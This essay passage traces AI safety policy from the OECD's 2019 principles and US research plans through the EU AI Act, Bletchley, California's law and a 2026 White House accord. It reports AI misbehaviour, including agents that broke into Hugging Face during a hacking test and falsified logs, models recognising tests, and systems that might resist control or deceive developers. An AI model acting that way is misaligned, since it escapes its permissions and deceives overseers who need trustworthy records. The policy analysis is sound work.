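The OECD's database of national policies confirms that Japan prepared the *AI R&D Guidelines* as a basis for discussions at the G7 and the OECD. The ideas also reached the OECD through people. Osamu Sudoh, who chaired the Japanese conference, and Susumu Hirano, who chaired its committee on the principles, were Japan's members of the expert group that advised the OECD on its own principles. The OECD also lists Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, and Verity Harding of DeepMind as members. Researchers at those two companies had helped write the papers on reward hacking and safe interruption.

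The OECD's committee on the digital economy agreed to form the group in May 2018. Wonki Min of South Korea chaired it, and its more than 50 members were experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and campaign groups. Between September 2018 and February 2019, the group met twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May.

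The result, the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), has five principles:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. human-centred values and fairness
3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

Controllability is no longer a principle. In its five principles, the OECD does not mention reward hacking or loss of control, or ask for a way to shut a system down. It comes closest under human-centred values, where it recommends safeguards "such as capacity for human determination". A stop button could be one of these safeguards, but the passage is about rights and democratic values, so a reader is more likely to think of a person's right to have a human decide on a loan.

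At least two members of the expert group knew the Japanese text well, so the group must have been aware of the idea. The OECD's account of the drafting does not explain why the group left it out. One plausible reason is that Japan had written for developers, who can look for reward hacking, while the OECD addressed its principles to everyone with a part in AI, including the organisations that buy and operate it. The OECD also wanted a text flexible enough to "stand the test of time", which favours general wording. Neither reason explains why the group also left out the ability to switch a system off, which matters to operators as much as to developers.

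### The principle on robustness, security and safety

The fourth principle has three parts. The first is that AI systems should, throughout their lifecycle, "function appropriately" and not pose "unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, and other adverse conditions.

These terms resemble those of product safety law. For a robot lawnmower, cutting a dry lawn is normal use. Cutting a lawn where someone has left a toy is foreseeable use, picking up the mower while the blades are turning is foreseeable misuse, and heavy rain is an adverse condition. The maker should therefore fit a sensor that stops the blades when the mower is lifted, but it need not make the mower safe for someone who removes the sensor and uses the machine to attack another person.

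The word "unreasonable" allows some risk to remain. In its commentary, the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* notes that consumer protection law already identifies unreasonable risks, and leaves governments to decide how far that law applies to AI. This works for the mower because a regulator can count injuries and compare them with those from ordinary mowers, but nobody has a comparable record for a system whose worst failure would be very rare and very large.

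The word "foreseeable" also works better for products with a single purpose, because the more things a system can do, the more of its uses and failures its maker will miss. The OECD admitted in its preamble that the nature of future AI applications "may be hard to foresee".

The principle indirectly covers a wrong objective. If a mower is rewarded for short grass and shaves the lawn down to bare earth, it is not functioning appropriately. But the principle lists the circumstances in which a system might fail, and a system with the wrong objective fails in normal use. A maker who worked through the list would test the mower in the rain and near toys, but might never ask whether short grass was the right thing to reward.

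The OECD's definition of an AI system makes that question easier to overlook because it assumes that people have already defined the system's objectives. It describes a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". In November 2023 the OECD changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives", which is closer to how machine learning works, since a system can learn an objective in training that nobody wrote down.

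In the second part of the principle, on traceability, the OECD recommends that organisations be able to trace the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that somebody can analyse what it did and answer questions about it. In the third part, it recommends managing risks in every phase of a system's life. These risks include privacy, digital security and bias as well as safety, so the OECD kept the connection between fairness and safety that the White House had made in 2016.

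Under the OECD's principles, both traceability and the safeguards for human determination should be "consistent with the state of art", meaning as good as present methods allow. This qualification is fair to a small company, which should not have to make a scientific breakthrough before selling a mower, but it also makes the standard weaker where less is known. If nobody knows how to keep a very capable system under human control, an organisation can follow the principles without being able to control its system.

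### Forty-two countries and the G20

AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first 42 signatories as the OECD's 36 members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The Berkman Klein Center's *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019) gives the same total. Urs Gasser and Ryan Budish, of the Harvard centre, had served in the expert group. The number was 46 at the OECD's ministerial meeting two years later, according to a summary from the OECD (2022).

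The first 42 governments to adopt the OECD's principles did not include China or Russia. Russia had sent two people to the expert group, but the list of members shows nobody from China. In June 2019, G20 leaders meeting in Osaka welcomed a set of AI principles that the OECD describes as drawn from its own. The G20 includes China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, so within about a month governments that had not adopted the OECD's text had welcomed one based on it. Welcoming the principles did not commit any government to a test or a deadline.

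Governments agreed on "trustworthy" easily, partly because the word linked safety to commercial goals. In the preamble, the OECD called trustworthiness "a key factor for the diffusion and adoption of AI" and hoped to turn it into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". Governments could support making AI trustworthy whether they wanted more AI or feared it.

Documents could use "trustworthy" without agreeing on what it covered. The OECD's text uses it as a general term for all five principles, including economic growth. AIhub's announcement describes standards for systems that are "robust, safe, fair and trustworthy", listing trustworthiness separately from the three qualities it was supposed to include. The American research plan uses the word in still other ways.

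### The American research plan, 2016 and 2019

On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order called *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. According to a summary by the National Science and Technology Council four months later, the order told federal agencies to give AI research priority in their budgets, open up computing resources and data, train workers, and make sure that the country led in technical standards. The council also quoted a passage requiring agencies to protect "safety, security, privacy, and confidentiality" when sharing government data. These protections concern what might happen if the data got out, rather than what an AI system might do.

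In June 2019, the council published an update of the 2016 research plan, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which NITRD, the subcommittee on computing research, had overseen. The update kept the seven original strategies and added an eighth, on partnerships with companies, universities and allies. Most strategies begin with new text and keep the old text below it, which makes it easy to compare what the two versions say about safety.

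| Part of the safety strategy | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems" | Absent | New opening section |
| Four sources of danger, including goal misspecification | Present | Unchanged |
| Explanation, trust, verification and validation | Present | Same wording |
| Attacks on AI systems | One paragraph | Same paragraph, with much more in the new section |
| Examples of federal work | NASA's software for predicting faults | Guidance on self-driving cars, three programmes against attacks, the defence strategy |
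| Long-term safety and value alignment | Two sentences | The same two sentences |

The wording of the paragraph on long-term safety therefore stayed exactly the same under the new president. The first strategy also kept its heading on research into general-purpose AI, so the government continued to recommend both.

The council's drafters kept the paragraph, but this is weaker evidence of support than it may seem. The council reported that nobody who commented on the 2016 plan had asked it to remove any of the seven strategies, and the drafters left the rest of the old safety text almost unchanged too. They may have valued the paragraph, or simply had no reason to delete it. They added nothing to it, although researchers had been given three more years to work on the problems it lists.

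The new section starts with what people had learned since 2016 about how AI systems fail. The council wrote that someone can make a system do the wrong thing through adversarial examples (inputs an attacker has altered to fool it), learn the wrong thing through data poisoning (corrupting the data it learns from), or reveal the wrong thing through model inversion (working backwards from its answers to private training data). The council added that technical solutions "remain elusive".

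All three examples involve an attacker. A system can also do or learn the wrong thing when nobody attacks it, as the cleaning robot does, but the new section mostly discusses adversaries. Beside it, the council listed two IARPA programmes announced in December 2018 and a DARPA programme announced in February 2019, and described them together as efforts to combat attacks on AI. The list also mentions the Transportation Department's guidance on self-driving cars, under which 14 companies had published voluntary safety assessments by May 2019, but it includes no programme on wrong objectives.

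Other parts of the section are closer to accident prevention. The council argued that "safety by design" could mislead people into leaving safety to designers, when it matters at every stage from design and model building through verification, deployment and monitoring. The OECD had listed nearly the same stages, in the same order, a month earlier in its definition of an AI system's life cycle. Jim Kurose, who worked on AI for the White House science office, had helped lead the OECD subgroup on the life cycle, so the list likely reached the council through him.

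The council wanted new methods to establish that a system "does exactly what it is supposed to do and no more". The words "and no more" are useful because they cover side effects like the broken vase. But the council equated this standard with meeting the specification, and a robot that hides dirt may meet its specification exactly.

The section ends by discussing more advanced systems. The council called for ways to make "the creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" safe and secure, and wrote that these methods must scale with AI's capability. It also wanted new measures for the safety of "increasingly powerful systems". These sentences would suit a research agenda on long-term misalignment, although the council did not mention superintelligence.

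They also raise a difficulty that the council didn't discuss. It wanted safety measures that depend on what human evaluators can understand, so that policymakers and the public could judge the results. That is sensible for a simple machine such as a lawnmower, but as a system becomes more capable, evaluators understand less of what it does. Measures limited to what evaluators understand may therefore not scale as the council wanted. This is a more serious form of the problem that Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight.

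The updated plan uses "trustworthy" inconsistently. In its account of the public comments, the council described trustworthy AI as including "fairness, ethics, accountability, and transparency", a list that omits safety. In the safety strategy, trustworthiness mostly means safety and security. A passage on trust kept from the 2016 plan says that people tend to trust complex systems that are transparent, credible, auditable, reliable and recoverable. "Credible" there means that users accept the system's outputs, so a confident system that is often wrong can be credible without deserving their trust.

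A technical standard would have to settle such questions so that the result could be measured. The 2016 plan had named ten subjects on which AI needed standards. Safety was one, and the control of emergent behaviour came under another. The plan also called for numerical measures of "trust and competency". Its best example of a success was a set of standard tests for emergency response robots, devised by NIST, the US standards institute, which let buyers compare models and learn what each could do. The plan acknowledged that such tests covered only their own fields. A fire department can test whether a robot climbs stairs, but no similar test could establish that a system was trustworthy in general.

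### Who asked for the changes

In September 2018 the government invited comments on the 2016 plan. It received nearly 50, fewer than a third as many as the White House had received in 2016. The National Science and Technology Council described them as "calling for greater attention to making AI trustworthy". Three of the responses show how different those requests could be.

The researchers' association AAAI repeated much of its 2016 text, including the request for a discipline of AI safety engineering and the description of Bostrom's 2014 book as "recent". It was as sceptical of superintelligence as before, but did not ask the government to drop the long-term paragraph. Its newer suggestions included systems that examine their own limits, and AI that monitors other AI for dangerous behaviour and shuts it down safely.

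One sentence in the plan's new section closely resembles one of AAAI's. The association had written that AI safety engineering could learn from "existing practices in safety engineering" in other fields. The council wrote that "engineering trustworthy AI systems" could benefit from borrowing those practices. If AAAI was the source, the drafters replaced "AI safety" with "trustworthy AI" and "loss of control" with "potential misbehavior". They also improved the argument by adding that AI had problems of its own and needed new techniques, whereas AAAI had seen no difference between AI and other autonomous systems. The council again left out AAAI's suggestion that some decisions might need limits on their speed and scale.

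The emphasis on attackers is close to what IBM had asked for. IBM Research AI's *Response to RFI on National AI R&D Strategic Plan* (2018) lists adversarial samples, poisoning and inversion in the same order the council later used, though these were standard categories and other people may have suggested them too. IBM also warned that security software produces too many false alarms even when its error rate is tiny, and the council's new section mentions the need for very low error rates when systems handle large volumes of data. If a program examines 50 million events a day and wrongly reports one in 10,000, analysts will receive 5,000 false alarms a day and soon stop looking at them.

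IBM's comments also show how little a claim of robustness may mean. Researchers often tested a model *f* by letting an attacker change an input *x* by some small amount δ. They called the model robust if its answer stayed the same for every change up to a chosen size ε:

*f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Testers tried only the attacks they knew, and IBM pointed out that new attacks often broke a defence before its inventors had formally published it. The measure of a change's size was also a problem. It corresponds poorly to what people notice in pictures, and it means very little for malicious software, where altering a few characters can completely change what a program does. The council asked for research on proofs of robustness against whole classes of attackers, which would address the untried attacks but not the poor measure of size. Even a perfect result would cover only deliberate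 changes to an input, so a medical model could pass and still fail on patients with a disease that was not in its training data.

IBM wrote about value alignment in its comments on ethics rather than safety. It explained that learning systems find their own paths to a solution, including undesirable ones that the training examples don't rule out. This problem is close to reward hacking, and the council's new section on safety doesn't include it.

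MITRE (2018) thought the seven strategies were still right, but criticized the 2016 plan for not setting research agendas for agencies, which it said had weakened the plan. It proposed specific outcomes, a lead agency for each, regular progress reports, and close checks of agencies' budget requests. The council instead repeated that its plan did not define specific research agendas, though it said the plan set an expectation for the government's research as a whole.

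MITRE also gave an example of a wrong objective in a product that millions of people used. Critics had suggested that YouTube's recommendation system, which was designed to increase viewing time, led people to more and more extreme videos. If they were right, nobody had attacked the system or intended the result. Viewing time was a convenient substitute for what viewers or society wanted, just as the amount of visible dirt is a substitute for how clean an office is. MITRE used the case to support research on the social effects of AI, which was a separate category from safety, so the engineers responsible for safety might not see it.

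MITRE's most practical idea was to adapt the environment to suit the machines. One robot football league uses an orange golf ball, a green pitch of fixed size and a shared overhead camera, so that teams can work on cooperation instead of vision. MITRE thought roads could likewise carry signals that automated cars read easily. This reduces the number of unforeseen situations, the danger that the White House had described as the open world, but MITRE acknowledged that it won't help with pedestrians and weather.

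### A place in every framework, or one item on a list

The umbrella term helped people who cared about safety. A government that endorsed trustworthy AI could hardly argue that safety was not its concern. Safety also gained allies, because people who wanted auditing or better records for the sake of fairness were asking for things that safety engineers need too. And a permanent heading for safety lets later drafters add new ideas without having to persuade everyone that the subject belongs there.

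A list has the disadvantage of treating a precondition, here safety, as one quality among several. Suppose an official scores two systems out of ten on each of the OECD's five principles. The first gets two for safety and nine for everything else, an average of 7.6. The second gets seven for everything, an average of 7. An official who goes by the average will choose the first system, which is dangerous. The OECD wrote that its principles "should be considered as a whole", which might mean that a system has to satisfy all of them, but an official could also read it as permission to balance one against another.

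A more serious criticism is that adopting "trustworthy AI" as the general term removed the question of what happens when control fails. The table compares how five texts treat that question.

| Text | Place of safety | If a system misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's draft, July 2017 | Controllability, safety and security are three of nine principles | Shut it down, cut it off from networks or repair it |
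| EU guidelines, April 2019 | One of seven requirements, with robustness | Use a fallback plan or a stop button |
| OECD, May 2019 | One of five principles, with robustness and security | Nothing specific |
| Pentagon advisory board, October 2019 | "Reliable" and "governable" are two of five principles | Disengage or deactivate it |
| OECD, revised in May 2024 | One of five principles, with robustness and security | Override, repair or decommission it |

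The criticism applies to the OECD's 2019 text, which said less about failed control than the Japanese draft behind it. But the Japanese draft had a longer list and still included shutdown, and the EU experts covered shutdown under trustworthiness. The OECD's drafters could therefore have kept both the list and the word without leaving the question out. They chose to omit it, and their text was so general that the omission was easy to overlook.

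The OECD had promised to review its principles after five years, and it concluded in its report that they remained relevant but needed updating, partly because of generative AI. The revised text of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls for mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems that risk "undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The OECD also moved traceability and risk management out of the safety principle and into the principle on accountability, which left the safety principle shorter and more clearly about safety.

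The OECD's 2024 revision supports the argument for a permanent heading on safety, since the OECD could add the missing safeguard without a new agreement on whether safety mattered. But the text under the heading remained incomplete for years. Japan had proposed shutdown and repair in 2017, and the OECD did not add comparable measures until 2024. It asked for them only "as appropriate" and did not discuss a system that might have a reason to keep people from using them.

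## What governments did with the deferred risks, 2020 to 2026

Governments kept the accident framing after 2019, and the European Union turned some of it into law. In 2016 the White House had put off the danger that people might lose control of a very capable system, but governments began to name it in 2023. In September 2026 an American president renamed all AI "super intelligence", but the safety commitments he signed the same day were voluntary.

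### Accidents after 2019

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) restated the accident framing for American policymakers. Arnold and Toner wrote it for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, and borrowed three categories of failure from DeepMind's safety team. In a robustness failure, unexpected inputs make a system malfunction. In a specification failure, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In an assurance failure, people can't adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

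Two of their invented disasters involve a power company whose software switches generating stations on and off according to predicted prices. In the first, an engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge surplus of electricity into a public feed, so the software shuts down several plants and causes a blackout. The company then adds a filter for bad data. Later, during a long heat wave, the software constantly changes the turbines' output to take advantage of high prices, and dozens of turbines break because it wasn't programmed to account for wear and tear. The filter doesn't help because all the data is correct. An agency that asked only for robustness would have prevented the first blackout but not the second.

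Assurance is hard partly because companies check only a sample of a system's decisions. Suppose a system makes a million decisions, 10 of them disastrous, and inspectors check 1,000 at random. There is about a 99% chance that they will see none of the 10. (The numbers are invented, but Arnold and Toner make the same point about extreme cases.)

They also wrote that a system might "actively resist being controlled", either by design or through a strategy it learned in training. Their example, an autopilot that overrides the pilots because engineers gave it a stabilisation feature, illustrates resistance by design. They give no example of learned resistance, the kind that worried the Future of Humanity Institute in 2016.

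They recommended sharing reports of accidents and near misses, funding safety research, building a national platform for testing AI, and cooperating internationally. They thought accident prevention might even be a subject on which to engage China, which faced the same risks as other countries.

Congress had already told NIST, the standards institute, to write a framework for managing AI risk, and NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The voluntary framework treats safety as one characteristic of trustworthy AI, along with others such as privacy and fairness. Its practical advice on safety is familiar: simulate, test, monitor, and keep the ability to shut a system down. But NIST also says that if catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". NIST's advice therefore covers development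 as well, whereas the White House had written in 2016 only about not deploying an unsafe system.

The EU's AI Act (2024) made much of the 2019 expert guidelines compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's life. Developers must make these systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect them against poisoned data and adversarial examples. Article 14 requires human oversight, including a stop button or similar procedure, and calls for overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much.

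The Act lists emergency triage among the high-risk uses, so it would cover a hospital model that learned to treat heart attacks last to shorten the average wait. Article 15 would be poor at catching that fault, because the model could still meet its requirements for accuracy, robustness and security. A separate article on risk management would be more useful, because it requires developers to look for foreseeable dangers to health. Article 14 leaves the same gap as in 2019, because it does not discuss a system that has a reason to keep people from pressing the stop button.

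These duties were still not in force at the end of 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved them to December 2027 and August 2028.

### Loss of control gets a name

In May 2023 the Biden administration updated the American research plan, adding a reference to existential risk from general AI to its safety strategy. The 2016 version had two sentences on long-term safety, which did not explain why people were worried about it.

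The international position changed in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the most capable AI models at Bletchley Park in England. The Bletchley Declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It says substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

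The declaration's phrase combining "unintended" with "alignment" is awkward, probably because so many governments had to accept it. "Unintended" comes from the accident framing, and "alignment" comes from research on machines with the wrong goals. The drafters did not give a date before which the risks could be ignored, or explain how control might fail. The declaration committed its signatories to little beyond more research and more meetings.

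Two days earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order with more force. It defined a class of powerful models partly by their ability to cause serious harm through "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deception or obfuscation. It required companies training such models to report their plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the revocation among his achievements, describing it as the removal of "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

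The EU's AI Act addresses loss of control indirectly. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and stricter ones for those that pose "systemic risk". A model is put in the stricter group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists the risks such models might pose. The list includes models that copy themselves and repeats the Bletchley phrase about control and alignment word for word. Recitals aren't binding, but Article 55 is, and it requires developers to evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025.

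In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that fills in the detail. It names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess, and defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes it lists include misalignment, deception, power-seeking and resistance to having one's goals changed. The experts of 2019 had cut their explanation of how general AI might lose alignment, but six years later a compliance document defined the idea. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy Article 55 some other way.

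A California law signed in September 2025 was more specific still. It requires large developers to report certain "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include cases where a model deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is close to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and developers must report it within 15 days. The federal government has been hostile to state laws of this kind. According to the same White House fact sheet, Trump signed an order in December 2025 to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with "varying State laws", though an executive order cannot repeal state laws.

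In September 2024, China's standards committee TC260 included loss of control in the first version of its AI safety framework. It warned that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control one of its principles. In this document, at least, *kekong* therefore means keeping AI under human control, though that doesn't establish what the term meant in 2017. The framework is guidance, but Chinese regulators can turn guidance into standards quickly.

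Governments also paid for a shared account of the evidence. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, came out in February 2026. It has more than 100 contributors and makes no policy recommendations. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which roughly match the 2019 categories of misuse, accident and structure. It places loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliable answers. According to the report, current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but could not yet escape control, and models had become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

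Classifying loss of control as a malfunction keeps it with officials who already know how to deal with malfunctions. It also encourages them to rely on testing, which is less reliable now that some models have been found to recognise tests.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley meeting. Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

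Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The government said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle wanted to protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions". Nearly all of these risks involve misuse. But Kyle also said the institute's work wouldn't change, and what it did later partly supports this. That July it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research, much as Owen Cotton-Barratt had suggested to MPs in 2016.

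The American reasons were more political. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned his department's institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center would test models under voluntary agreements, resist burdensome foreign rules, and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

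The word "demonstrable" matters more than the new name because some risks are much harder to demonstrate than others. Researchers can show that a model helps a novice make a virus, but it is much harder to show that a future model would resist its overseers. By the time anyone can, it may be late to start working on the problem. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, so the 2016 division between research and rules survived a change of party.

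The U.S. government was less willing to accept international rules. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation promoted AI exports and adoption, and the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents "the rejection of global governance" as part of its message.

### Agents outside their test

By mid-2026 the administration was worried enough about hacking to want early access to new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, praises the removal of regulation but acknowledges that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations". The order lets companies volunteer their most capable models for government scrutiny before release. According to heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National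 Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Secrecy may be sensible for a benchmark that measures hacking, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the process looks for anything else.

In July, during a test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions by itself. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 agents were involved and that they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

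People can describe such an incident in at least three ways, and each suggests a different response.

| Description | What went wrong | Natural response | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | The test environment failed to contain the agents | Repair it, record the incident and share the lessons | Agents that tamper with the record |
| Security breach | An intruder entered a system without permission | Close the hole, restrict hacking ability, decide who is liable | Why the agents went there |
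| Misalignment | The agents pursued something nobody wanted them to pursue | Hold the model back until its developer understands the cause | That a better barrier might have stopped them anyway |

The descriptions are compatible, and a sensible government would want all three responses. But some responses take more work than others. A company can repair a test environment in days and go on training the same model. If the fault is in the goals the model learned, repairing the environment only hides it until the next gap appears.

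The falsified logs are a reason not to treat the Hugging Face attack as an ordinary accident. Investigators of the Tempe crash could trust the car's records because the car would not have altered them. Every proposal for sharing incident reports, from the White House's in 2016 to Arnold and Toner's, relies on records that investigators can trust in this way. Anyone investigating the Hugging Face attack had to work with evidence that the agents had tried to falsify.

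### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models" during training and deployment
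2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that somebody fixes the problems

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, the same three that Lutnick's department had called demonstrable. It also includes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that closely fits the summer's incidents. The promise combines all three descriptions because hacking is a breach, "unintended" suggests an accident, and the sentence begins with alignment.

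The signatories also want technology that "behaves as intended". The White House wrote in 2016 of avoiding "unintended behavior", so the accident framing has outlasted three presidencies. Alignment, which was a topic for long-term research in 2016, is now also something to monitor in models that companies are training.

The accord is a weak safeguard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law, appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. An auditor who has to judge whether controls are "operating as intended" can pass a company whose controls work as it intended but are too weak. None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model while it fixes a problem. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had made a stronger promise, also voluntary, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could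 not keep its risks below thresholds they had set.

The accord does improve on the letters that carmakers once wrote about themselves, because it includes outside evaluation, and the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the beginning of February 2027.

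### Super intelligence as a brand

The same day as the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" as the reason for the change. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reported that Trump disliked "artificial" because it makes intelligence "sound fake". Hindustan Times suggested that he also wanted to improve the technology's reputation, at a time when 71% of people in one poll preferred stricter guardrails.

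The order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so it does not reverse the White House's 2016 conclusion that superintelligence should have little impact on policy. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces that definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This includes both spam filters and the triage model.

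The definition closely follows the OECD's 2019 definition, including its assumption that people have set the system's objectives. The OECD has since dropped that assumption. In American law, a "super intelligence" is therefore a system whose goals humans defined, which excludes the case that worried Bostrom. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition, which would be an opportunity to drop the assumption too.

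For now, because of the renaming, officials who want to write about systems far more capable than people no longer have a word for them. The 2016 committee dismissed the danger from such systems too quickly, but its readers knew which danger it meant.

Oddly, the order on vocabulary issued on 29 September binds the agencies it addresses, while the safety accord of the same date binds nobody. Since 2016, wording and duties have often changed one without the other.

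| Text | On control or alignment | Duty on companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House policy report, 2016 | Long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Unintended issues of control" | None |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Models that evade human control by deception | Report plans and test results, until January 2025 |
| AI Act and code of practice, 2024 and 2025 | Loss of the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents |
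| California's law, 2025 | Models that deceive their developers to subvert controls | Report incidents |
| TC260's framework, 2025 | Prevention of loss of control | None by itself |
| White House accord, 2026 | Monitoring of "capabilities and alignment" | None in law |

By this measure, the EU and California have gone furthest in addressing the deferred risks. Their laws still mostly require companies to look for these risks and report them, and largely leave companies to decide how much risk is too much.

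### The dialogue with China

Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days before the accord. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American account that the two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese foreign ministry kept the term "artificial intelligence" and said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

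Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, was plainer about loss of control than the official texts, and treated it as a current matter for diplomacy. He suggested that the United States and China might discuss uncontrollable autonomous agents, as well as the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

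The channel could help with a problem that none of the 2016 documents foresaw. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, it would look to the hospital like an American attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents are either accidents or unexpected behaviour during research, or deliberate attacks with AI. The victim can't easily tell which has happened, so a quick and credible message from the other government might prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one side tells the other. An American government that relies on voluntary accords may find the first step harder, and it can't warn China about incidents it hasn't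 heard of.

On 10 November Bessent added that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for coordination to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

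AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Bessent told CNBC after his return that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the interview he referred only to a "major military operation", which covers much less, since most military decisions are minor. Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but clearer agreement in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

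"Involved" is also weaker than it sounds, because it could describe a commander who only switches a weapon on, a case that had worried Richard Moyes in 2016. Trump and Xi could next settle the wording at a fourth meeting, planned for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
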